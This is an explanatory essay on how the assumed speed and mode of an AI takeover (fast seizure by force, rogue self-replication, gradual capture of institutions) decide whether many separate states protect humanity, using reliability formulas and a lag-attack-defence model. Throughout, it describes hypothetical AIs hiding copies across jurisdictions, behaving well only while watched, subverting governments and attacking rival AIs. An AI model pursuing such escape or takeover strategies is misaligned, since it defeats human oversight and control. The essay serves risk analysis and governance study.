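# How the assumed speed and mode of an AI takeover decide whether political fragmentation helps or hurts

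## Fragmentation, takeover speed and takeover mode defined

Political fragmentation is the division of the world among many authorities that separately control force, law and computing infrastructure. Today's system of roughly two hundred sovereign states is fragmented, and a world government would end that. People who worry that a hostile artificial intelligence (AI) could take control from humans disagree about whether fragmentation would protect them. Some expect many separate states to be harder to defeat than one, while others expect the most careless state to undo the work of the rest. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of takeover in mind. Three claims recur in the debate.

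| Takeover assumed | Claim about political fragmentation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fast seizure of power by force | It is irrelevant | The AI overpowers every state before any can respond, so their number makes no difference |
| Slow spread of AI copies outside anyone's control | It hurts, because the least watchful state decides the outcome | Copies survive wherever a government cannot or will not remove them |
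| Gradual capture of institutions from within | It helps | The AI must subvert many separate governments, courts and armies, and any of them may catch it |

The claims can all be true at once because each describes a different event. Someone who thinks the first event is most likely will call the number of states a distraction, while someone who expects the third will want to keep as many independent governments as possible.

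### Political fragmentation and AI multipolarity

The opposite of fragmentation is a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005). A world government with such powers would be a singleton, and so would an AI that had defeated every rival. There are many degrees of fragmentation between a singleton and the present world. For example, the members of a military alliance may pool command of their armies but keep their own courts, and a small state may have its own police while most of its software runs in data centres abroad.

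AI multipolarity, as distinct from political fragmentation, is the existence of several advanced AI systems of comparable power that are not under one control. Writers use the word "multipolar" for both, which can cause confusion. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls a programme of deterrence, nonproliferation and containment among rival states a "Multipolar Strategy". In *the polarity problem draft*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a future multipolar if several superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people) shape it together, and unipolar if a single superintelligence wins.

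Political fragmentation and AI multipolarity can exist separately, as two imaginary worlds show. In the first, two hundred states run their ministries, armies and power grids on one company's model. This world is as politically fragmented as ours, but it has no AI multipolarity, and if the model has a hidden goal, all two hundred states are exposed to it at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw defeats several seemingly independent defences at once. In the second world, there is only one state, with five rival laboratories that each have their own advanced AI. The five systems might monitor one another, but a takeover would require capturing only one government and one army.

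An argument for AI multipolarity is therefore not an argument for political fragmentation. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one superintelligence defeats all others, humanity has a ten percent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people may keep some influence as junior members of a coalition, much as small states do now. For this reason they tentatively prefer the multipolar outcome, though they grant that long wars among AIs could kill the humans caught in between. Their argument does not depend on the number of states. In the world of two hundred states and one model, humanity still has only a single ten percent chance of a good outcome.

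### What counts as a takeover

A takeover happens when AI systems with goals undesirable to humans come to make the most consequential decisions about the future. This can happen without anyone dying. The definition excludes a dictator who rules through obedient AI, and an attack that wrecks civilisation and destroys the AI.

A 2021 classification sorts the best-known takeover stories by three variables. The first is speed, meaning whether AI capability jumps far faster than past progress would suggest. The second is whether one AI system takes over or many do. The third is alignment, which covers what unwanted goals the systems pursue and whether those goals arose because developers trained for the wrong objective (outer misalignment) or because the systems picked up some other goal during training (inner misalignment).

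Four stories cover the combinations of takeover speed and number of AIs. In the "brain-in-a-box" story, familiar from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a single AI becomes superintelligent very quickly in a world much like today's, after which nobody can stop it. Andrew Critch's "flash economy" is about as fast but has several AIs. They become superintelligent within months, divide the Earth among themselves to avoid fighting, and run an economy that people come to depend on. The second part of Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" is slow and has many AIs. They take on more of society's work over the years, behave well as long as people would switch them off for misbehaving, and break free during a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster. Daniel Kokotajlo's "soft takeoff" story begins similarly, but then one AI buys more hardware than its competitors, improves itself faster,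 and becomes able to defeat everyone.

Researchers had no clear favourite among these stories when Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed them about five years ago. The survey asked leading AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how it happened. On average, they gave a probability of 16 percent to the superintelligence story and 16 percent to the second part of "What failure looks like". They gave 18 percent to the first part, in which AI systems pursue crude targets such as reported crime figures and humans gradually lose control. The remaining half was split among war, misuse and other causes. The two slow stories from "What failure looks like" together received about twice the probability of the fast superintelligence story.

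The classification has no variable for the number of states, and its "speed" is only how fast AI capability grows.

### Three clocks

That growth is the first of three clocks. Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability rises from roughly human level to far beyond it, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord define it in just this way, as the time between the two levels. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives his three categories:

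- slow takeoff, which takes decades or centuries
- moderate takeoff, which takes months or years
- fast takeoff, which takes minutes to days

Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort applied to improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"). Once the AI does most of the improving itself, each gain adds to the effort behind the next, and Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely. The guide disputes this argument and identifies its most controversial step as the assumption that either growth becomes explosive before the AI does most of the work, or the AI is close to doing most of it.

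Others measure takeoff by economic growth. AI Impacts, a research group, lists Bostrom's categories alongside a test from Christiano, which counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be very fast, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, doubling would take about 23 years. A takeoff can also be slow in technology but abrupt in output. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves steadily but remains a small part of the economy until it is almost transformative. For such reasons, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* favors describing takeoff by how long it takes to move between stated levels of ability.

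The second measure of speed is how long the attack takes, from the AI's first hostile move to its control of the decisions that matter. This can differ from the speed of takeoff, the growth in the AI's capabilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) ties sudden loss of control to a fast takeoff, but a historical analogy in the paper suggests that a takeover can be sudden without one. In March 1973, the coalition of Chile's president, Salvador Allende, raised its share of the congressional vote from 36 to 44 percent. Six months later the armed forces overthrew him, and seventeen years of military dictatorship followed. The military already had the means for a coup, and only their use was sudden. An AI could likewise spend years in positions of trust and then carry out its attack within a day.

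Chin's analogy for gradual loss of control also combines a slow build-up with a sudden crisis. On 6 May 2010, a single large sell order and the reactions of high-frequency trading algorithms sent American share indices down and back up in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. The automated trading that made this possible had spread over years.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a similar separation by algebra. In their model one AI leads and tries to disable a rival AI before the rival can protect itself. Write *T* for the takeoff time of either AI, *A* for the attack time (what the leader needs to plan and carry out its attack), *D* for the defence time (what the rival needs to prepare) and *L* for the lag time (how far the rival trails the leader). Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack is complete at *T* + *A* and the defence at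 *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader wins if

*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, which reduces to *A* < *L* + *D*.

Takeoff time doesn't directly affect the outcome if both AIs need equally long for takeoff, which in this model ends as soon as an AI is loose and able to plan an attack. With an attack time of 30 days, a lag of 10 and a defence time of 10, the rival is ready with ten days to spare, whether takeoff lasted a week or a decade. If the defence time is 25 days instead, the leader wins. A quick takeoff may also leave rivals less time to copy the leader's improvements, so takeoff time can still affect the outcome through the lag.

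A third timescale is the time human governments, companies and armies need to notice an attack, agree on what it is and act. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that very rapid AI progress will force decisions much faster than existing institutions were designed to make them. Sandberg (2018) likewise warns of gaps between the speed of a system and the speed of its oversight, but also notes that machinery responds slowly, so faster computation does not speed up physical action to the same degree. An attack that requires new factories or weapons would be slower than one that runs entirely over networks.

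Takeover speed is therefore how long the attack takes relative to how long the response takes. A six-week attack is slow for a security team that can disconnect a data centre within hours, but very fast for two hundred governments that must first negotiate a treaty. Bostrom's takeoff categories do not determine takeover speed, because a moderate takeoff of a few months may be too fast for most legislation, while a slow takeoff of several decades could end in a coup that takes an afternoon.

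All three clocks affect the chance to learn from mistakes. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of jailbreaks, which are ways of talking a language model out of its safeguards. Developers now repair such a weakness in the next version of the model. A slow takeoff would let them continue to do so, but in a fast one they might have to find every weakness before release, since the system could become too powerful to modify safely before they repaired it.

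AI may also speed up the response. Suppose it lets a hundred years of technical progress, at today's pace, happen in one. If only the leading project speeds up, a one-year lead is equivalent to a hundred-year lead today. But if every state, firm and army speeds up equally, gaining a one-year lead becomes as hard as gaining a hundred-year lead is now.

### Three modes of takeover

Takeover mode is how AI systems gain control. The most direct mode is seizure by force, which includes cyberattacks and sabotage as well as weapons. Discussions of it focus on decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals combined. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the threshold depends on the period, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also says that domination requires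 much more than the power to destroy, because a ruler may have to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones.

Researchers disagree about how large a lead must be to be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who finds it plausible that a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI progress becomes explosive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that even very advanced AI would give such an advantage over competitors only slightly behind. Both papers discuss states or companies using AI against each other, but an AI acting for itself would face the same threshold. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the question of whether propaganda and superhuman persuasion could produce a decisive advantage without any physical or cyber attack.

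Rogue replication needs no such advantage at the start. AI systems copy themselves onto new machines and gain money and computing power outside anyone's control. They are dangerous because there are many of them and it is difficult to find them all. A jurisdiction that cannot or will not remove them from its territory gives them a haven. This mode does not fit neatly into Chin's scheme, in which a single agent causes a sudden loss of control and AI's deep integration into society causes a gradual one.

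In gradual capture, a misaligned AI, or several acting together, slowly gain control of institutions from within. They might draft a ministry's regulations, choose its suppliers and screen its staff, biasing each decision slightly. Gradual disempowerment looks similar from outside, but no AI plans it. Humans lose influence because institutions that rely on AI outcompete those that rely on people. Chin's example of gradual loss of control, in which AI displaces workers until they cannot afford basic needs, is a case of gradual disempowerment.

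One takeover can pass through several modes. Escaped AI copies could gather strength in a haven and later seize power by force. In Christiano's slow scenario, the takeover starts inside institutions and becomes open during a crisis. Mode also doesn't determine speed. Copies might spread across badly secured servers in hours, while a war of conquest might last for years. Each claim in the table assumes one mode and one speed, and may not hold if either changes.

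### Before, during and after an attempt

Political fragmentation can also matter at different stages, and it may help at one and hurt at another. Before any takeover attempt, it influences who builds dangerous AI, how carefully they build it, and who is watching. This stage matters most in slow takeover scenarios, in which people keep deploying unsafe systems for years despite warnings. The usual explanation for this is competition among firms and states. A brain-in-a-box takeover requires only one bad decision. Someone could believe that two hundred states would fall as quickly as one and still think that rivalry among them makes an attack more likely.

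During a takeover attempt, the number of separate authorities determines how many targets the AI must defeat or deceive, and how many governments must act together if the defence requires all of them.

Recovery is possible only while humans can still reverse the result, and the point of no return differs greatly between the stories. In the brain-in-a-box story, it comes once the AI has become superintelligent. In the first part of "What failure looks like", there is no identifiable moment, because people hand over a little more control each year. An AI may also do enormous damage without achieving domination, for instance in an attack that ruins most countries and destroys the AI too. That would not be a takeover, but how well the survivors could rebuild would depend partly on whether some state had kept its own government and armed forces, as well as computers that the attack did not reach.

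## How the defences of separate states add up

Whether more states mean more safety depends on how many of them must "hold" against an attack for humans to stay in control. A state holds if it keeps AI systems from taking over its government, armed forces and computing infrastructure. Depending on the takeover, every state may have to hold, or a majority or even a single state may be enough.

The names for the two extreme cases come from economics. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer asked how individual contributions combine into a public good, a benefit that a whole community shares. Under his "weakest link" rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. His example was Anarchia, a low-lying island whose inhabitants each build a stretch of dyke. As Brooks retells it in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, the sea floods the whole island once it rises above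 the lowest stretch. Under the "best shot" rule, only the largest contribution counts. For example, if an asteroid were on course for Earth, one successful interception would protect every country (*Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods*, Econ Focus, 2015).

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to his original article, Hirshleifer (1985) writes the weakest-link rule as *X* = min *x*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ is person *i*'s contribution and *X* is what the community gets. The best-shot rule replaces the minimum with the maximum. Both rules describe amounts, such as metres of dyke. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies them to the chance of a successful defence, which may depend on the lowest point of a single wall around a city, or only on the highest wall if there are several.

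### The three formulas

Engineers use related formulas to work out how likely a machine is to keep running when some of its parts may fail. Adams, in *Binomial Distribution And The “k-out-of-n” Case*, a note from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, sets them out. Suppose there are *n* states, each holds with probability *p*, and they are independent, so that the fall of one makes the fall of another neither more nor less likely. The chance of avoiding a takeover is then:

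- *p*ⁿ if every state must hold (weakest link)
- 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ if one holding state is enough (best shot)
- the sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of [*n*! / (*i*!(*n* − *i*)!)] × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ if at least *k* states must hold

In the last formula, the part in square brackets counts the ways to choose which *i* states hold. A majority of ten states means *k* = 6.

Spare parts do not always make a system more reliable than a single part. Adams describes a rescue mission that has eight helicopters and needs six, each with a 0.8 chance of working throughout. The mission has a 0.797 chance of success, slightly less than the chance that a given helicopter works. He adds that this calculation ignores common-cause failure.

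### Ten states against one unified authority

Suppose ten independent states each hold with probability 0.8, while a unified authority governing the same territory holds with probability 0.95. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how well a state would resist a hostile AI.

| What avoids a takeover | Chance with ten states | Chance with a unified authority | Better arrangement | Chance each state needs to match the unified authority |
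|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten states hold | 0.107 | 0.95 | Unified authority | 0.995 |
| At least six hold | 0.967 | 0.95 | Ten states | 0.78 |
| At least one holds | 0.9999999 | 0.95 | Ten states | 0.26 |

The chance that all ten states hold is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. For a majority, the chances of exactly six, seven, eight, nine and ten states holding are 0.088, 0.201, 0.302, 0.268 and 0.107, which add up to about 0.967. If one survivor is enough, the AI must defeat all ten, and the chance of that is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

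The takeover mode determines which row applies. If AI copies that survive in a single haven can eventually take over everywhere, the defences of all ten states must hold. If the danger is gradual capture, a majority of free states may be enough to outvote and outspend the captured governments. Even one free state may be enough if it can help repair the institutions of the others.

Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still reach opposite verdicts. Someone who expects rogue replication will choose the unified authority, because its 0.95 chance of holding is far better than the ten states' 0.107. Someone who expects gradual capture will choose the ten states, because their chance is then 0.967, slightly better than 0.95. More accurate estimates of how well each state would hold need not settle the disagreement, because the two people are applying different formulas. The same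 disagreement arises for any unified authority whose chance of holding lies between 0.107 and 0.967.

The choice of 0.95 for the unified authority matters to someone who is unsure which mode to expect. The ten states are less than two percentage points more likely to hold than that authority when a majority suffices, but 84 points less likely when all must hold. Anyone who puts more than about 2 percent probability on the case in which all must hold, and the rest on the majority case, should prefer the unified authority. If that authority held with probability only 0.6, the threshold would be about 43 percent.

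### Common-cause failure

Real states are not independent, since many of them buy the same software, cloud services and chips. If a shared flaw defeats them all with probability *c*, and their defence otherwise succeeds with probability *R*, the overall chance that it succeeds is (1 − *c*) × *R*.

With *c* = 0.1, the chance that a majority holds falls from 0.967 to 0.87, and the chance that at least one state holds falls from nearly 1 to 0.90. The unified authority, at 0.95, is now better in every row of the table. Adding more states cannot restore fragmentation's advantage, because all the states fall together a tenth of the time, which limits the chance of success to 0.9.

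The two arrangements are equally safe when (1 − *c*) × *R* = 0.95, or *c* = 1 − 0.95/*R*. If a majority must hold, *c* is 1 − 0.95/0.967, or about 1.8 percent. If one survivor is enough, it is almost exactly 5 percent. A fairly small risk of shared failure can therefore cancel the benefit of having ten separate states.

This comparison assumes that the unified authority's 0.95 already includes the risk of the flaw. If it does not, and the authority uses the same defective software, its chance falls to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The ten states are then ahead again, at 0.87 and 0.90, because the flaw reduces both sides' chances by the same proportion. Common-cause failure favours unification only if the unified authority is less exposed to it, for example because it tested its systems better or bought them from several makers. Separate states could also buy from different makers, so they may be able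 to reduce the risk by varying their technology instead of unifying.

When all ten states must hold, shared risk can help, because failures that happen together leave more occasions when no state fails. Suppose each state's overall chance of holding stays at 0.8, but half of its 0.2 chance of failure now comes from a shared flaw, which has a 0.1 chance of making all ten fail. Without the flaw, each state holds with probability 0.8/0.9, or about 0.889. The chance that all ten hold is then 0.9 × 0.889¹⁰, or about 0.28, compared with 0.107 when failures are independent.

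If every failure came from one shared cause, the ten states would all hold or all fall, and the chance of success would be 0.8 under every rule. Whether failures share a cause also explains why Hirshleifer takes the minimum, as when one flood hits every dyke, while the engineers multiply the parts' chances of working. In the engineers' case each additional part has its own chance of failing, so the result can be worse than the weakest part alone.

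A fast seizure by force can come close to the extreme case in which all states' defences fail together, because an AI strong enough to defeat one state might defeat all of them at once. The claim that fragmentation is irrelevant in a fast takeover therefore depends on this kind of common-cause failure.

Nuclear engineers have to decide which parts of a plant might fail together. The American regulator, the NRC, looks for groups of components that share a mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. It also warns that uncertainty in the modelling can cause engineers to overestimate shared failure. Similarly, two defence ministries that use the same AI model may be unequally exposed to its flaws if only one of them connects it to weapons.

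### Unequal states and unequal effort

Real states also differ in size and skill. Suppose eight of the ten hold with probability 0.95 and two with only 0.2. The average is still 0.8, but the chance that all ten hold falls from 0.107 to 0.027. The chance that at least six hold rises to 0.996, because the eight strong states usually provide the majority by themselves. Inequality can therefore make fragmentation look worse if the concern is havens and better if the concern is capture.

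A majority of states may not hold a majority of power, so six small countries might be unable to resist four large captured ones. For cases between the extremes, Hirshleifer ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. Counting only the smallest gives the weakest-link rule, and weighting all equally gives a simple sum. A realistic model of takeover might likewise weight states by their armies or computing power.

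How well a state defends itself also depends on what it expects other states to do. Varian shows that if only the best defence counts, the state with the most to gain relative to its costs makes all the effort and the rest make none. If that state then holds out with probability 0.8 and the other nine fall, the chance of success is 0.8 rather than nearly 1, which is lower than the unified authority's chance.

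Laboratory evidence suggests that people free ride, or rely on the efforts of others, less than simple theory predicts. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) predicted that free riding would be greatest when only the best contribution counts and least when the smallest one does. Econ Focus reports that the experiments confirmed this, but that people contributed more under every rule than simple theory predicted. Ten states that each made enough effort to have a 0.26 probability of holding out would still match the unified authority if only one had to survive.

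### Attackers who choose their targets

The formulas also treat the attack as fixed, whereas an AI could choose where to strike. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2010) studied a game in which an attacker needs to capture only one target and a defender must keep them all. In one version, whoever commits more resources to a target wins it. Theory predicts that the attacker will strike at most one target, chosen at random. In the experiment, 96 students played the game with four targets, and the attackers struck at most one of them more than 80 percent of the time. In a second version, committing more resources only improved the odds of winning a target. Theory predicted an equal attack on all four, but attackers still chose a single target almost 45 percent of the time.

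The figure of 0.107 is based on each of the ten states facing its own attack and having a 0.8 probability of holding. An AI that concentrated on one state would have only one chance to break through, but that state's probability of holding might be well below 0.8. An AI that could easily copy itself might be able to attack all ten at full strength.

A unified authority also faces this problem, because it still has many data centres, ministries and bases to protect. In the first version of the game, a single defender sometimes does best to protect nothing. If keeping every target is worth 200 to the defender and capturing one is worth 80 to the attacker, the defender should protect nothing 37.5 percent of the time with four targets and 75 percent of the time with ten. A single command may still be better than separate states at deciding how to defend the targets.

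### Help, obstruction and the competence of a unified authority

States can also affect each other's chances during an attack. Suppose an AI attacks two states in turn. If each holds with probability 0.8, independently of the other, the chance that at least one survives is 0.96. But if the first state fell, the AI might use that state's servers and troops against the second, reducing the second state's chance to 0.5. Both would then fall with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the chance that at least one survives would be 0.90. If the first state's fall instead served as a warning and raised the second state's chance to 0.9, the chance that at least one survives would be 0.98.

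Some states might be able to isolate themselves from a careless neighbour. Brooks points out that a landowner on Anarchia could build a dyke around all of his own land, including the side facing his neighbour, and stay dry even if the neighbour built nothing. The weakest-link rule would then no longer apply, but this takes extra building. Two people who each own half of a square island need dykes on four sides if they cooperate, and a fifth dyke if one of them builds between the halves. Likewise, a state that could cut its networks off from infected neighbours would be safer, though doing so would have drawbacks and would not protect it against weapons that cross its borders.

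A unified authority may be more competent than separate states because it can coordinate their efforts. Varian's model shows how this works when success depends on the state that makes the least effort. Suppose each of ten states values success at 1, effort costs 0.1 per unit in nine of them and 0.5 in the tenth, and the chance of success is 1 − e⁻ˣ, where *x* is the lowest effort. The tenth state stops when the chance of success reaches 0.5, because further effort would cost it more than it gains. The other nine gain nothing by exceeding the tenth state's effort. An authority that counted all ten states' benefits and costs would continue until the chance reached 0.86. A treaty under which the nine paid for the tenth state's defences could achieve the same result without a world government.

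Unification could also make defence worse. A single leadership may impose one mistaken policy everywhere, with no independent neighbour whose better results would reveal the mistake. If the unified authority were only as capable as one of the ten states, it would hold with probability 0.8, which is lower than the ten states' chance of success when a majority or a single survivor is enough.

Small differences in competence become large over repeated attacks. An authority that holds with probability 0.95 each time has only a 0.60 chance of surviving ten independent attempts. Ten states that need a majority to hold each time have a 0.72 chance. Adams similarly calculates that a vehicle with a 1 in 400 chance of failing on each mission completes a hundred missions with probability 0.779. He assumes that engineers return it to its original condition before every mission. The ten states' figure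 likewise depends on the survivors being able to restore any fallen state before the next attack.

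## Fast, decisive takeover: whether a second power has time to respond

If the number of states makes no difference in a fast takeover, the reason must be that their defences all fail together. The argument for expecting this has four steps:

1. One AI gains the means to defeat everyone else combined.
2. It attacks before any rival has a working defence.
3. No state can hold out because it is remote or physically strong.
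4. Two hundred states therefore fall as surely as one, so their number makes no difference.

This is no argument for a world government, which would fall just as surely.

### How a small lead could become decisive

Bostrom's case for a decisive strategic advantage depends on timing. If takeoff is short compared with the gap between competing projects, the leader may finish before anyone else has started. A longer takeoff can have the same result if progress speeds up towards the end. In an example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, an AI takes a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence, and the leading project starts six months before the next. The AI takes nine months to reach the "crossover point", after which its own work drives most of its improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. The leader therefore finishes in month twelve, three months before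 the follower reaches the crossover point. Bostrom concludes that this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes similar reasoning by people who expect the first state or company with superintelligence to dominate the world. They argue that once AI systems do most AI research, the best system improves fastest, so a small lead grows. The leader then uses its AI to develop and mass-produce weapons such as drone swarms, missile defences and cyberattacks that prevent an enemy from retaliating. Finally, it shuts down all other AI programmes by threat or force. This argument assumes that humans keep control of the winning AI. An AI acting for itself could take the same steps, but it would need control of laboratories and factories, or people willing to run them for it.

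Better AI may not bring military victory. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats achieving that victory as a separate difficulty for an American national AI project, in addition to staying ahead of other countries. An AI could be far better than its rivals at research and still have to build and test what it designs. Some experts expect AI to take over much of human work without ever producing weapons that let one power defeat all others.

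Countries with better technology have also failed to win wars, as the United States did in Vietnam. But that was a limited war, and the United States withdrew when it decided that winning was no longer worth the losses. An AI whose goals required control of the world might not withdraw.

### Distance and physical strength

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of physical strength that might stop an AI. A state with missile submarines at sea can retaliate even after it has lost its capital. *The three main doctrines* quotes Aschenbrenner, who thinks superintelligence would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Better sensors and targeting would improve missile defence, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. But these factories would take time to build, and other states might notice them. Nuclear weapons may therefore lengthen an attack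 even if they cannot prevent it. A cyberattack on the launch systems would be quicker, but the AI would have to be almost certain of reaching all of them.

Retaliation also deters an AI only if it has something to lose. A system that runs in a few large data centres could lose them all to missiles, whereas one with hidden copies in many countries might survive.

An AI might ignore a remote island with few computers and no long-range weapons, because it would gain little by attacking. The islanders would survive, but the takeover would still have succeeded, because the AI would make the most consequential decisions about the future. To defeat the argument, a state has to be able to contest those decisions, and remoteness alone does not make that possible.

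### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

The Lag-Attack-Defence model of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein addresses whether a rival can complete a defence in time. In the model, an attack permanently disempowers any opponent that has no defence in place, and a completed defence protects its owner permanently. The first AI to finish takeoff wants to remove rivals that could interfere with its plans, so it immediately starts preparing an attack. The second starts preparing a defence as soon as its own takeoff ends.

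The leader therefore wins if its attack time is shorter than the rival's lag time plus defence time (*A* < *L* + *D*). Takeoff time, *T*, does not affect the outcome because a longer takeoff delays the attack and the defence equally.

Timing favours the leader, because the rival must prepare its defence faster than the leader prepares its attack, by a margin larger than the lag between their takeoffs. If the lag is longer than the attack time, no defence can be quick enough, because the attack is over before the rival has finished takeoff. If defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins even with almost no lag.

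Nobody knows the three times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat them as uncertain quantities with normal (bell-shaped) distributions. They give two examples, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Lag time | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | Almost 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | About 0.003 |

The times can be in days or weeks, as long as the unit is the same throughout. In days, the leader in the top row completes its attack an average of 57 days before the rival is ready. In the bottom row, the rival is ready an average of 12 days before the attack. The standard deviation of that difference is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days, so the leader wins only if the difference shifts from its average by at least about 2.75 standard deviations in the leader's favour.

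These results are clear-cut partly because the assumed uncertainty is small. If the lag and the attack time in the bottom row each had a standard deviation of 10 days instead of 3, the leader's chance would rise from 0.003 to about 0.20.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect defence to take longer than attack, because attackers have the advantage in cyberspace when both sides invest little. Suppose a network has a hundred flaws, and each side finds one at random. The defender repairs the flaw it found, but there is only a 1 percent chance that the attacker found the same one. With more investment, the advantage can shift to the defender. If the defender repairs 90 flaws and the attacker finds ten, there is still about a 67 percent chance that at least one of those ten remains open. If the defender repairs 99, that chance falls to 10 percent.

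### When a leader that could win might not attack

An AI that could win might still not be confident enough to try. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein extend the model so that the leader compares the expected value of attacking with that of leaving its rival alone. If *p* is its estimated chance of success, it attacks when

*p* × *u*(victory) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(failure) > *u*(no attack),

where *u* is the value that the AI gives to each outcome. Suppose victory is worth 100, peace 20 and a failed attack 10. The leader then attacks if it thinks its chance of success is above 11 percent. If retaliation made a failed attack worth −100, it would need a chance above 60 percent.

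An AI that does not know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself, because its attack is less likely to succeed if it is behind, and a rival may already be preparing to strike.

The model leaves out bargaining, although a deal could spare both sides a conflict. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that such a deal would last, because the leader would still gain by attacking after the rival had made its concessions. If the AIs had a lot to gain from trade, the leader might have a reason to keep the deal.

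### Which states count as defenders

The model is about AIs, so a state counts as a second defender only if it has a comparable AI under separate control. Two hundred states that depend on the leader's AI contain no second defender, but a single state with five competing laboratories might contain four.

Defence time also includes political delay. With the table's 15-day lag and 30-day attack, a rival AI that needs three days to prepare is ready on day 18, counting from the end of the leader's takeoff. But if its government takes another 20 days to let it change military and civilian networks, the defence is not ready until day 38, too late to stop the attack.

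A successful defence keeps humans in control only if the defending AI is on their side. If it has unwanted goals, the result may be two powerful AIs and no human control. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans would probably do better with several AIs than with one, but their model predicts only whether a rival AI survives.

States without advanced AI can sometimes act too, for instance by bombing or disconnecting the leader's data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a world in which the threat of sabotage between states keeps AI development slow. According to the paper, this would be stable only if states could see into and disrupt one another's AI projects.

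Takeoff time does matter for this kind of response, because the government does not have to go through takeoff itself. It has *T* + *A* from the start of the leader's takeoff to notice the danger, decide and strike. That is 13 days if takeoff lasts seven days and the attack takes six, and more than a year if takeoff lasts a year. A slow takeoff may therefore give human governments time to act, even though it does not help a rival AI.

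Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hesitate to apply the model to a conflict between AI and humanity, because humans have no natural equivalent of takeoff or lag, and disempowering them would probably look more like a conventional war than a cyberattack. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein instead applies a bargaining model of war to that conflict. He argues that AIs and humans are especially likely to misjudge each other's strength, since AI capabilities are hard to measure, and to have trouble making promises the other side can trust.

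### Many defenders with linked fates

If the leader has more than one rival, it must satisfy *A* < *L* + *D* for each. It may also have to divide its resources among several attacks, which makes each one slower. For both reasons, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a single winner to become less likely as the number of AIs grows.

How much less likely depends on how quickly the best-prepared rival can defend itself. Suppose the leader can attack everyone at once without losing speed, and three rivals would be ready 20, 50 and 400 days after the leader's takeoff ends. The leader must attack within 20 days to defeat them all. Adding a hundred rivals that need 400 days would not change this deadline, but removing the quickest rival would extend it to 50 days.

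Rivals' outcomes are also correlated because they face the same attacker. If every rival would be ready after 30 days, and the attack is equally likely to take 5 days or 60, the leader has a 50 percent chance of defeating a single rival. It has the same chance of defeating ten, because a 5-day attack defeats all of them and a 60-day attack defeats none. Treating the ten contests as independent would wrongly give 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent.

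More rivals help if the uncertainty is about whether each rival will be ready in time. If the attack takes exactly 30 days, and each of ten rivals has an independent 20 percent chance of being ready by then, the chance that at least one is ready is about 89 percent. Someone who calls the number of states irrelevant is therefore assuming either that almost no state could be ready in time, or that success depends almost entirely on how fast the AI can attack.

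### Assumptions about takeoff, attack and defence

The basic model gives both AIs the same takeoff time. This may be wrong if one developer takes more care over safety. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention the "alignment tax", the loss of capability that may come from making an AI share human values. If the leader's takeoff lasts *T*₁ and the rival's *T*₂, the leader wins if

*A* < *L* + (*T*₂ − *T*₁) + *D*.

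Any extra time the rival's takeoff requires has the same effect as extra lag. With a lag of 15 days, a defence time of 3 days and an attack time of 30 days, the rival is ready on day 18, which is in time. If its takeoff lasts two weeks longer than the leader's, it is ready only on day 32, and the leader wins.

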